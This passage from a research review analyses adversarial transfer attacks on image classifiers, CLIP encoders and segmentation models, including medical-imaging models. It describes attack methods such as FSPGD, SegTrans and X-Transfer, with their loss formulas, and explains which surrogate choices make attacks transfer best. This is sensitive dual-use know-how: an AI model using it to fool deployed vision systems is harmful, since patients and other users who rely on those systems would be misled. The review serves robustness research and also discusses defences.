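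Training the surrogate on the other half of the data substantially weakened same-architecture attacks on all three tasks. When the surrogate and target already had different architectures, changing the data made a substantial further difference only on retinas. The effects of data and architecture therefore seem to overlap on X-rays and tissue, where architecture mattered more. On retinas, the two mattered about equally.

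Bortsova and colleagues also used a good noise control. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each adversarial perturbation, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. At the budget they chose, the shuffled perturbations lowered the AUC by at most 0.01. At three times that budget, shuffled FGSM perturbations lowered the AUC on retinal images from 0.86 to 0.73, so this control matters more as budgets grow.

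But both halves of the data come from the same collection and have the same labels, so the experiment changes the training images without changing the domain. The two-by-two table needs a third column for a change of domain. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) fills in part of that column by keeping the architecture fixed and varying how many images and classes the two models share.

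| | Same images | Other images, same source | Different domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | Bortsova and colleagues; Richards and colleagues | Bortsova and colleagues; Richards and colleagues | One CDA result |
| Different architecture | Bortsova and colleagues; most work on ImageNet | Bortsova and colleagues | Most results for CDA, BIA and CDTA |

The top-right cell is nearly empty. Its CDA result is the attack from ChexNet on an ImageNet DenseNet-121, where the matching architecture gave no advantage. But random noise did almost as much damage as the attack, so there was hardly any transfer for the architecture to improve.

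BIA's results also suggest that architectural similarity between the surrogate and the target doesn't explain why some attacks cross domains easily. The ResNet-50 car classifier kept 31.7% accuracy when the surrogate was ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same network. Using DenseNet-169, which is from a different family, reduced its accuracy to 9.6%.

### Shared images and shared classes

Richards and colleagues question the usual assumption that an attacker has the target's exact training data. They argue that companies often publish the type of model they use but seldom their labelled data. For example, a patient who wants to fool a hospital's pain-detection system could collect photographs of faces, but would probably not know exactly which categories of pain the hospital uses.

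To study this, they trained the surrogate and target each on half of a dataset's images and half of its classes, and varied the overlap. On CIFAR-100, for example, each model learned 50 classes. The two models shared as few as two classes or as many as all 50, and anywhere from none to all of the training images in those shared classes. Both models always used the same ResNet architecture. They attacked the target using PGD with 1,000 steps and measured success by how much its accuracy fell on test images from the shared classes.

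If similarity helps attacks transfer, their success should rise with both kinds of overlap. The table gives the correlations. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Mini-ImageNet contains 100 ImageNet classes at low resolution.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
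| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, sharing more training images clearly helped the attacker. Sharing more classes did not help consistently, and on CIFAR-100, attacks tended to succeed more often when the models had fewer classes in common. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for why the correlation between shared classes and attack success is positive in some cases and negative in others.

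Some of the irregularity may come from the test itself. If the models share only two classes, all the test images come from those two, so the result depends on which images are randomly drawn. Results did vary more between runs when the overlap was small. The perturbation budget was also large, at 0.3, or about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise of that size could cause many errors by itself, and there was no noise baseline to check this.

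A modified attack, *masked PGD*, removed most of the irregularity. The attacker hides a random selection of the surrogate's class scores, computes the step, and averages over 100 such selections. This keeps the perturbation from depending on a single wrong class, such as a similar breed of dog, that the target may not have. With masked PGD, success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet hardly depended on the number of shared classes and rose steadily with the proportion of shared images.

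Richards and colleagues suggest that an attacker can estimate a lower bound on success by training two models with few shared classes and no shared images, then using one to attack the other. This bound is less reliable for a real target because the experiments did not vary the architecture or the source of the images, and a real target may differ in either.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, could also make models less accurate under attack when the surrogate and target had different classes. On Mini-ImageNet, the loss reached 5.9 points compared with ordinary training, and it tended to grow as the overlap in classes shrank. However, the researchers had adversarially trained both the surrogate and the target, so part of the loss may arise because attacks built on an adversarially trained surrogate are stronger.

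### Does a larger source dataset help?

Attacks built on ImageNet may cross domains because the dataset is so large. Zhang and colleagues recommend large datasets because generators trained with only 5,794 bird photographs and a bird classifier did little damage on the CIFAR datasets. Their results for the other datasets are less clear.

The next table gives the target models' accuracy under attack by BIA with attention. For generators trained on ImageNet, it shows the range across four surrogates. The car and aircraft figures are averages over two target models, SENet-154 and SE-ResNet101.

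| Target | Clean | Trained on birds | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 82.9% | 55.2–71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 54.2% | 21.7–39.0% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 71.7% | 69.7–70.6% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 87.3% | 88.0–91.8% |
| Cars | 93.2% | 54.7% | 36.3–62.9% |
| Aircraft | 92.0% | 55.2% | 14.1–44.9% |

The generators trained on ImageNet were far stronger than the bird-trained generator on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and aircraft. But the bird-trained generator did slightly more damage than any of the four ImageNet generators on SVHN, and it beat three of them on cars. It was trained on about 200 times fewer photographs, none of which were meant to show cars or house numbers.

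This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training-set size, because the bird photographs are also less varied and the surrogate is a different network. A cleaner test would train the same network on 5,794 random ImageNet photographs. Bortsova and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test by halving the surrogate's training set. Attacks on retinal images and X-rays became weaker, which suggests that size matters when the domain stays the same.

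Similarities in how the surrogate and target were trained may be another cause of the bird classifier's success on cars. Zhang and colleagues took the bird, car and aircraft classifiers from the same training framework, DCL, and all three may have started from the same ImageNet weights.

### Shared pretraining

If a car classifier started from ImageNet weights, an attack on an ImageNet surrogate could disrupt features that the classifier inherited. The two models have different domains, but the car classifier retains some of the features learned by the surrogate or a similar model.

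Zhang and colleagues' fine-grained targets probably began from ImageNet weights, although the paper does not say. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers normalise pixel values with the same constants as ImageNet models, as a fine-tuned model normally would, while the coarse-grained classifiers use different constants. Starting from ImageNet weights would help explain why the ResNet-50 aircraft and car classifiers were as vulnerable as the ImageNet one, although a CIFAR-100 classifier without these constants was also vulnerable.

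The results on bird classifiers suggest the same thing. The targets in the CDTA experiments were trained from scratch, and BIA with attention made them wrong 41.3% of the time at a budget of 16/255. Zhang and colleagues' bird classifiers were wrong 60.5% of the time at only 10/255, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. This evidence is weak because the architectures also differed and the CDTA researchers blurred BIA's images.

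Bortsova and colleagues tested the effect of shared weights directly. They trained each architecture from ImageNet weights and from random weights, and attacked every combination. They trained all the models for a given task on the same medical images. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Target starts from | Surrogate starts from | Architecture | Retina | X-ray | Tissue |
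|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Random | Different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random | ImageNet | Different | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Random | Random | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

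On retinal images, pretraining mattered more than architecture. Attacks between two pretrained networks with different architectures reduced the target's AUC to 0.24, while attacks between two randomly initialised networks with the same architecture reduced it only to 0.44. When all the networks were pretrained and shared an architecture, the AUC fell to 0.00, meaning the target ranked practically every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one.

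The mixed rows, where only one of the two models was pretrained, show that shared pretraining matters, not pretraining as such. A pretrained retina target kept an AUC of 0.86 when attacked using a randomly initialized surrogate with a different architecture. Pretrained surrogates also did worse than randomly initialized ones against randomly initialized targets.

The effect was smaller on X-rays and absent or reversed on tissue. Bortsova and colleagues note that it was larger where pretraining improved ordinary accuracy more. ImageNet weights raised the clean AUC by 0.08 on retinas, by 0.03 on X-rays, and not at all on tissue. A plausible reason is that a network keeps inherited features only where they are useful for the new task. With only three tasks, though, the correlation could be a coincidence.

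They also tested targets trained on a tenth as much data (about 3,900 photographs for the retinal task), with surrogates trained on the other half of the collection. This resembles an attack on a company with a small private dataset. Randomly initialized targets were almost immune, while pretrained targets did worse under attack on all three tasks, including tissue. But the pretrained targets were also clearly more accurate on clean retinal images and X-rays, so a developer with little data may still want to use pretraining.

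These experiments measure the effect of shared pretraining when the surrogate has also learned the target's task, but a cross-domain attacker may have only the original public model. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022) studies two such cases. In the first, the attacker happens to choose the exact model that the target was fine-tuned from, such as an ImageNet VGG-16. In the second, the attacker uses an ImageNet model with a different architecture, such as a ResNet-50. Earlier attacks on fine-tuned models required the attacker to know more, for example that the target's first layers had been kept frozen.

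The paper also offers a way around the missing classes. ImageNet has no class for "batteries" and several for clocks, so neither "batteries" nor "alarm clock" has an exact counterpart. For each of the target's classes k, the attacker feeds n_k example images to the public model and averages its predictions:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} f_A(x_j)$$

This average represents "batteries" as a mixture of ImageNet classes, so the attacker can compute a loss and a gradient on the public model. The method then uses that gradient to guide a search that queries the target. Because it relies on queries, it is not a pure transfer attack, and its success can't show how well an attacker could do with shared weights alone.

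### One perturbation for many CLIP models

Vision models are now often pretrained on much larger collections than ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder on picture–caption pairs from the web, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent them). The trained model can classify images from a new dataset without training on it, by comparing each image's embedding with those of the class names.

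In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for a single perturbation that fools many CLIP models on any image. They optimise it on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 12/255. Like BIA, the attack minimises the similarity between a surrogate model's features for the clean and altered images, but it uses the encoder's final embedding instead of a middle layer.

The surrogates come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders, but each step uses only a few of them. The attack picks those with the highest values of

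$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

R_i is a running average of encoder i's recent loss, which is high if the perturbation doesn't yet fool that encoder. In the other term, n_i counts the picks of encoder i and n counts all picks, so the term favours encoders that the attack has rarely picked. With a pool of 16 encoders, picking one per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8.

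The pool of surrogates seems to matter more than the selection rule, though Huang and colleagues credit the rule for much of the attack's success. Average success in classification was 48.4% with a single surrogate, 66.9% with random picks from the pool of 16, and 69.2% with the selection rule. The pool of 64 raised it to 75.6%.

The next table shows attack success on eight datasets, averaged over nine encoders outside the pool. As in this section's first table, success is the share of clean accuracy that the targets lost.

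| Test dataset | One surrogate | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 97.8% |
| German traffic signs | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.7% | 87.6% |
| Food | 49.9% | 80.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 27.6% | 65.0% |
| Cars | 26.3% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 31.2% | 63.4% |
| STL-10 | 19.2% | 57.1% |

The perturbation was optimised on ImageNet but did more damage on every other dataset except STL-10. If similar content made attacks stronger, the damage should be near its highest on ImageNet and near its lowest on traffic signs.

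Accuracy again fell much less on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, but this time the same nine encoders classified both datasets, so the target models can't explain the difference. The datasets also share nine of their ten classes. The most likely remaining cause is the images, particularly their resolution. Enlarged CIFAR-10 images have little fine detail, which might make it easier for a perturbation to dominate.

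X-Transfer has no random-noise baseline either. But the same encoders lost only about 3% of their accuracy on average to a perturbation from AdvCLIP, an earlier attack on CLIP models, which suggests that most of X-Transfer's effect comes from the pattern of its perturbation.

### Domains after web-scale pretraining

Huang and colleagues call their attack cross-domain because the same perturbation works on images from different datasets. Here the term refers to the images under attack, whereas the intra-domain and cross-domain settings depend on the models' training data. The nine target models didn't need training on traffic signs or cars to be tested. Like the surrogates, they were trained on large collections of web images and captions.

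One target was even trained on the same MetaCLIP data as one of the surrogates the attack picked most often. Huang and colleagues describe the setting as strictly black-box, which is fair because they kept the target encoders out of the surrogate pool. But they did not exclude encoders with the same pretraining data, so the attack on at least one target was partly intra-domain.

The surrogates' pretraining mattered more than the photographs used to optimise the perturbation. Huang and colleagues report that the attack worked regardless of which dataset supplied those photographs. However, CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced perturbations that looked like such images. An attacker who uses a specialised surrogate against a general web-trained model, or the reverse, may still face a change of domain.

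Further training can weaken the attack even between related models. Huang and colleagues applied the perturbation to four vision-language models, which connect a CLIP-type image encoder to a language model and answer questions or write captions. On captions for everyday photographs, the perturbation from the pool of 64 lowered BLIP2's scores by 64.1%, but LLaVA's by 29.6% and MiniGPT-4's by 28.6%. On VizWiz, a set of questions about images, it lowered BLIP2's scores by 67.3% and MiniGPT-4's by only 4.0%.

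The distinction between domains is therefore meaningful, but it is of little use for predicting how well an attack will transfer unless the paper also states how both models were initialized. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, one on birds and one on cars, count as cross-domain even if most of their features come from those shared weights. A target trained from scratch on the same cars might be much harder to attack. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune one car classifier from public weights, train another with the same architecture from scratch, and attack both with the same ImageNet surrogate.

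## Why do attacks on segmentation models transfer poorly, and what improves them?

An attack on a segmentation model may not transfer even when the surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset. In published tests, the target loses anywhere from almost none to almost all of its accuracy, and much of this variation depends on the backbone. A simple attack can transfer almost perfectly between models with the same backbone, but the attacker needs a stronger method when the backbones differ, and even the best of these methods transfer poorly to transformers.

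### Two conflicting early results

An early test found hardly any transfer. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) trained three networks on Cityscapes with the same architecture but different initial weights. They ran two targeted attacks, DAG and Houdini, meant to make the predicted label map form a picture of Hello Kitty. The attacks gave at least 96% of the pixels their target labels on the surrogate but rarely worked on the other two networks.

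As a control, Xiao and colleagues trained and attacked image classifiers with the same architectures. Targeted attacks transferred well between the classifiers, so the researchers concluded that the problem lay in segmentation itself. But the segmentation task was harder, because the networks had to reproduce an entire picture rather than give one chosen label out of ten. DAG also stops once most pixels have the chosen label, and Demontis and colleagues had noted that attacks that stop early tend to transfer less well.

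*Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) came to the opposite conclusion with untargeted attacks, using a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 7.7/255). The table gives the mIoU of four target models on Pascal VOC when the surrogate is a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. The last column is for an attack that also rescales the image at random.

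| Target | Clean | Ordinary attack | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 16.1 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 80.6 | 39.0 | 18.6 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

The ordinary attack almost destroyed the performance of the DeepLabv3 that shared the surrogate's backbone. It did much less damage to the PSPNet that differed from the surrogate only in having a deeper backbone. Gu and colleagues did not repeat the targeted Hello Kitty test, so their results do not contradict those of Xiao and colleagues. Untargeted attacks can transfer easily even if targeted ones do not.

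### The backbone matters more than the rest of the network

The SegTrans experiments by Song and colleagues allow a larger test of the same pattern, because their twelve models combine four segmentation networks with three backbones. The next table shows the average share of clean mIoU that the targets lost, calculated for this report from the paper's scores.

| Surrogate and target share | Pairs per dataset | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
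|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 12 | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Backbone only | 36 | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Segmentation network only | 24 | 69.2% | 79.3% |
| Neither | 72 | 67.5% | 79.5% |

An attack made on a surrogate with the target's backbone works nearly as well as one made on the target itself. Knowing that the target is a PSPNet, for example, helps very little without also knowing its backbone. In the attacker's worst case on Pascal VOC, a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone lost only 33% of its score to an attack made on a DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNet backbone.

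*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) found a similar pattern in satellite images, but with much less success. The study used PGD to attack six models on four datasets. These models compare two images of the same place and label what has changed, for example from cropland to buildings. The attacks lowered an F-score, which combines precision and recall, by a relative 88.11% on average on the surrogate, but by only 4.43% on the other models.

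The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was from CPGNet to BGSNet, which use the same transformer encoder. In the reverse direction it was 12.76%. Transfer rates between two other models, whose encoders are from the same family but differ in size, were 10% to 12%. Without these four source-target pairs, the average transfer rate falls to 2.8%. Yu and colleagues caution that the link between similar encoders and higher transfer is only an association, since the models also differ in other ways.

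These rates are low partly because of the attack used. Its perturbation budget was 2/255, a quarter of what Song and colleagues allowed, and plain PGD lacks the refinements that help attacks transfer. Yu and colleagues warn against taking weak transfer in this test as a sign of security.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the backbone's design from that of its starting weights, because segmentation models with the same backbone often share pretraining too. Xiao and colleagues attacked three networks with identical designs but different initial weights, and the attacks hardly transferred between them. This suggests that shared weights matter more than shared design, but the attacks were targeted, which makes the comparison uncertain. Researchers could test this by training two PSPNets with ResNet-50 backbones from different random weights and testing whether untargeted attacks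 crafted on one also fool the other.

### What stops an attack from transferring

Researchers have proposed several reasons why attacks fail when the backbones differ, and the evidence for them varies.

**Per-pixel outputs.** Because a segmentation model labels every pixel, ordinary PGD maximises the average loss over all H × W pixels:

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW} \text{CE}\big(f_s(x')_i, \; y_i\big)$$

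A pixel that the surrogate already labels wrongly still contributes to this average, so PGD can keep making it more wrong while other pixels remain correct. Three attacks address this by changing how much each pixel counts:

- SegPGD adjusts the weights during the attack to direct it at pixels that the surrogate still labels correctly.
- CosPGD scales the loss smoothly, using the cosine similarity between the surrogate's prediction and the correct label.
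- TranSegPGD extends SegPGD with a two-stage procedure meant to improve transfer, and selects pixels partly by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The changes improve transfer only slightly. In Song and colleagues' comparison on twelve pairs of models, PGD lowered the target's mIoU by 29.8 points on average, and the three attacks lowered it by 31.5 to 32.8. An ordinary attack with momentum lowered it by 41.8. Focusing on the wrong pixels therefore can't be the main reason attacks transfer poorly.

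Gu and colleagues suggest that per-pixel outputs could also hurt transfer by making the attack overfit quickly, because averaging over so many pixels gives a gradient that fits the surrogate very precisely. Transfer began to decline after about five steps with a ResNet backbone but showed no decline even after 10,000 steps with a VGG backbone, so averaging can't be the only cause. In their tests on classifiers, attacks also overfitted ResNet more than VGG, which they attribute to ResNet's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers.

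A perturbation made for one segmentation network may not work on another because the networks enlarge their receptive fields in different ways. The receptive field is the part of the image that can influence the label of one pixel. Some networks apply their filters to more widely spaced pixels, while PSPNet averages features over regions of several sizes.

The clearest evidence comes from a test on a single network, in which Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet at full image size and reduced its mIoU to 2.2. When they shrank the same adversarial images to 75% before segmenting them, the mIoU was 56.1, and at 50% it was 64.0. The perturbation lost most of its effect when the image size changed, even though the weights were the same.

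Their remedy, dynamic scaling, resizes the image and its label map together by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. If ψ is the resizing, the loss becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW} \text{CE}\big(f_s(\psi(x'))_i, \; \psi(y)_i\big)$$

This is close to the random resizing used against classifiers, except that the labels have to be transformed along with the image. PSPNet's mIoU at 75% size fell to 2.9, and transfer to other networks improved, as the last column of the earlier table shows. The attack also stopped overfitting, so the attacker doesn't have to guess when to stop.

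Dynamic scaling ran for 1,000 steps, while the ordinary attack on ResNet surrogates ran for five, the number that transferred best. The extra computation does not explain the improvement, because dynamic scaling also transferred better when both attacks ran for 1,000 steps on a VGG-based FCN surrogate. It lowered a PSPNet's mIoU to 12.2, compared with 29.8 with the ordinary attack.

**Context.** Song and colleagues argue that a segmentation network can use nearby objects to correct a local error. If a perturbation disrupts a motorcycle, the network may still infer the motorcycle from its rider. They found that attacks succeeded more often when they blacked out the background around the objects. But a network trained on full photographs may also be easier to fool when an object is surrounded by black, so this test does not isolate the effect of context.

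Xiao and colleagues provide indirect support. They segmented two overlapping crops of an image separately and compared the labels in the overlap. The labels mostly agreed on clean images but often disagreed on adversarial ones, and the difference was large enough to detect nearly all of the attacks. The wrong labels evidently depended on perturbed pixels some distance away, so networks that use distant pixels differently may respond differently to the same perturbation.

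Park and colleagues observed that a segmentation network gives separate objects of the same class nearly identical features. In their example, the features of one car closely match those of other cars in the street, even after an attack with PGD, SegPGD or CosPGD. An attack then disturbs every car in much the same way, so the perturbation is less varied and perhaps less likely to affect a different network. Their feature comparisons show that the similarity exists, but not that it reduces transfer.

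### FSPGD: moving features away from the original and from each other

Park and colleagues designed FSPGD around this observation. Each step is an ordinary PGD step, but the loss compares features from a middle layer of the surrogate instead of using the predicted labels, so the attack needs no label map.

Let f_x(i) be the features of the clean image at location i, f_a(i) those of the altered image, and N the number of locations. The external loss rewards features that differ from the original ones at the same location:

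$$L_{ex} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f_x(i), \, f_a(i)\big)$$

The internal loss looks at pairs of different locations, p and q. It first selects the pairs that were similar in the clean image:

$$M(p,q) = 1 \;\text{ if } \cos\big(f_x(p), f_x(q)\big) > \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The threshold τ is cos(π/3), or 0.5. The attack then rewards making these pairs less similar to each other, where K is the number of selected pairs:

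$$L_{in} = -\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{p \ne q} M(p,q)\,\cos\big(f_a(p), \, f_a(q)\big)$$

For example, suppose two cars have the clean features (1, 1, 0, 0). If the attack changes both to (0, 0, 1, 0), neither resembles its original, so the external loss is as high as it can be for features without negative values. But the cars still have identical features. If the attack instead changes one to (0, 0, 1, 0) and the other to (0, 0, 0, 1), the external loss is the same, but the internal loss improves because their features no longer match.

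The formula allows p and q to lie on the same object. Two neighbouring pixels on the same road count if their features are similar enough, so the loss encourages variety within objects as well as between them.

FSPGD maximises a mixture of the two losses that changes over its T = 20 steps:

$$L = \lambda_t L_{ex} + (1 - \lambda_t) L_{in}, \qquad \lambda_t = t/T$$

The count starts at t = 0, so the first step uses only the internal loss. Halfway through, the two losses have equal weight, and at the last step the external loss has 95% of the weight.

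The ablation results only partly support the idea behind the internal loss. Used alone, the internal loss produced a weak attack, while the external loss worked well. Combining them with fixed equal weights was no better than using the external loss alone, and only gradually shifting the weights clearly improved the attack. Much of FSPGD's strength may therefore come from attacking middle-layer features, as feature-level attacks on classifiers already did.

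Park and colleagues also chose the layers by average transfer in their own tests, which is feedback that a real attacker would not have.

### How much FSPGD gains on Cityscapes

Park and colleagues never use the same encoder for the surrogate and target, which excludes the easiest cases. The next table shows the share of clean mIoU lost, calculated from their reported scores, when the surrogate is a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone and the budget is 8/255. For instance, PGD lowered the score of the PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone from 65.65 to 18.80, a loss of 46.85 / 65.65 = 71.4%. SegFormer and Mask2Former are transformers, and NI-FGSM is a momentum attack that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image.

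| Attack | Surrogate | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mIoU | 64.62 | 65.65 | 67.16 | 60.58 | 68.24 |
| PGD | 97.2% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 12.6% |
| SegPGD | 97.9% | 72.2% | 71.2% | 17.7% | 11.5% |
| CosPGD | 99.9% | 62.1% | 60.3% | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 97.5% | 77.0% | 74.6% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| FSPGD | 98.6% | 92.2% | 95.1% | 31.8% | 30.7% |

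CosPGD did the most damage to the surrogate but the least to every other network, so optimising harder against the surrogate's output can make transfer worse. Momentum was more effective than both older segmentation attacks on every target, as in Song and colleagues' tests.

FSPGD was the strongest attack on all four targets. It reduced mIoU to 5.12 on the PSPNet but only to 41.30 on SegFormer, which kept more than two thirds of its clean score. In the table, FSPGD lowered mIoU by 15 to 21 points more than NI-FGSM did on the convolutional targets, but by only 4 to 5 points more on the transformers. This contradicts Park and colleagues' description of the gains as most pronounced when the attack crosses from convolutional networks to transformers.

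The difference remained when the surrogate was a transformer. FSPGD built on SegFormer cut the ResNet-50 PSPNet's score by 84%, but Mask2Former's by only 41%. As in image classification, the transformers in this comparison seem harder to fool whichever kind of surrogate the attacker uses.

The dataset also matters. On Pascal VOC, PGD cut the score of a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone by only 30%, compared with 71% on Cityscapes. FSPGD cut it by 72% on Pascal VOC. PGD may have done badly there because Park and colleagues ran it for 20 steps. With five steps and a slightly smaller budget, Gu and colleagues cut the score by 53%, using the same kinds of surrogate and target. But on Cityscapes, five steps cut the score by 62%, less than 20 steps did, so the number of steps does not fully explain the difference.

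Adversarial training protects segmentation models from much of this damage. With a DeepLabv3 as the surrogate, FSPGD lowered the mIoU of an adversarially trained PSPNet from 73.53 to 57.77, a loss of 21%, while PGD lowered it by only 6%. A similar PSPNet trained with a more elaborate form of adversarial training lost 11% under FSPGD. In at least one case, PGD was the stronger attack on a defended model, lowering a DeepLabv3's mIoU to 62.27, while FSPGD lowered it only to 67.02.

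Developers can also use FSPGD's adversarial images for adversarial training. When Park and colleagues trained a PSPNet on them, its mIoU was 53 to 55 under five attacks generated on a PSPNet with a deeper backbone. When they trained the same network on PGD's images, its mIoU was 39.7 under PGD and 23.9 under FSPGD.

### SegTrans: hiding most of the image

SegTrans still computes the loss on the predicted labels but changes the surrogate's input. Song and colleagues reason that a perturbation built without access to the whole scene can't depend on how one network combines distant objects.

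They divide the image into N = 16 equal cells and choose a random region R_i in each. A mask keeps these regions and turns everything else black:

$$m_j = \min\Big(1, \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_{R_i}\Big)$$

Here **1** is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. With the default regions of 32 by 32 pixels, a mask would leave about 6% of a 512-by-512 image visible. At every step, the attack draws T = 5 masks and increases the total loss on the masked copies:

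$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{j=1}^{T} \text{CE}\big(f_s((x+\delta) \odot m_j), \; y\big)$$

The perturbation δ receives a gradient only in the unmasked region, so different masks update different parts of it. Over ten steps, these parts combine to cover the full image. When Song and colleagues replaced the masked copies with completely black images, the attack lowered mIoU by only 2.76 points, about as much as random noise did (2.53). Larger unmasked regions also weakened the attack, which fits the idea that including too much of the scene hurts transfer.

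The next table averages results over the twelve surrogate-target pairs that Song and colleagues used to compare attacks. The surrogate and target in each pair have different backbones. The last column estimates how much each attack typically changes a pixel value, based on the paper's image-quality scores. The budget allowed changes of up to 8.

| Attack | Mean fall in mIoU (points) | Typical pixel change |
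|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| SegPGD | 31.5 | 3.3 |
| TranSegPGD | 32.4 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 32.8 | 3.2 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 41.8 | 6.3 |
| EBAD | 43.0 | 3.3 |
| SegTrans | 51.6 | 7.6 |

The estimates use the definition of the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If r is the root mean square of the changes, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}(255 / r)$$

SegTrans has an average PSNR of 30.57, which gives r = 7.6. It therefore changes nearly every pixel by almost the full amount allowed, while PGD uses less than half of that amount. Some of SegTrans's advantage may come from adding more noise. The comparison is valid because all the attacks had the same limit, but it does not show how much the masks contribute by themselves. A fairer test would compare SegTrans with a version of PGD that changes pixels by the same amount.

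EBAD, which adjusts the weights of several surrogates as it runs, slightly outperformed momentum while changing pixels about half as much. It is also the slowest of these attacks. In a timing test on Pascal VOC, EBAD processed 1.00 image per second, SegTrans 1.93 and PGD 2.36. SegTrans was thus 18% slower than PGD on that dataset, and it was 23% slower on Cityscapes. Both slowdowns are modest, but they exceed the 6% maximum that Song and colleagues state.

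### Medical scans and attacks on frequencies

PGD can fail almost entirely to transfer between medical segmentation models, even with a large budget. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, studied networks that label organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans. They trained six architectures from scratch on each dataset, so no two shared pretrained weights. The scores are Dice coefficients, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which are similar to IoU but count the correctly labelled points twice.

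The table shows the fall in the Dice score on a set of abdominal CT scans. The surrogate is a UNet, a convolutional network common in medical imaging. FGSM, PGD and CosPGD use a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Fall on the UNet (points) | Mean fall on the other five networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| FGSM | 26.2 | 3.4 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 1.3 |
| CosPGD | 43.2 | 1.3 |
| VAFA | 56.2 | 43.4 |

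PGD did little more damage to the other networks than random noise. The single-step FGSM was weaker on the surrogate but transferred better, which again suggests that PGD overfits. The dataset has only 30 scans, and networks trained on so few may have less in common than those trained on thousands of street scenes.

VAFA, the exception, divides the scan into blocks and alters their spatial frequencies instead of changing pixels directly. It lowered the other networks' scores by an average of about 40 points or more with every surrogate in this test. Malik and colleagues found that frequency attacks transferred much better than pixel attacks on three of their four datasets, but not on the fourth, which covers head and neck tumours.

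VAFA has its own limit on frequency changes and does not have to keep each point within 8/255, so the comparison does not show that attacking frequencies works better at equal strength. On a measure of perceptual similarity, VAFA's scans were generally closer to the originals than those from the pixel attacks, though not for the heart scans. Its advantage may therefore come from large changes that are hard to see, which the usual pixel limit would forbid.

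## What happens to segmentation models when the training domain differs too?

Attacks on segmentation models get weaker when the attacker trains on a different dataset, but they can still do serious damage. In the GenSeg experiments, generators trained on another dataset did 41% to 64% of the damage done by generators trained on the target model's dataset. In a separate test, a generator trained on ImageNet, without any segmentation data, lowered the scores of Cityscapes models more than GenSeg's cross-domain generators did.

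The evidence is limited. GenSeg's cross-domain scores for semantic segmentation cover two network designs, both with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the ImageNet test covers two more.

### How GenSeg trains its generator

In GenSeg, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind BIA) train a separate generator for each dataset and task. Training works much as in BIA, with a pretrained ResNet-50 as the frozen surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255. A Gaussian filter smooths the generator's output before the projection, and the losses compare features from several depths of the ResNet-50.

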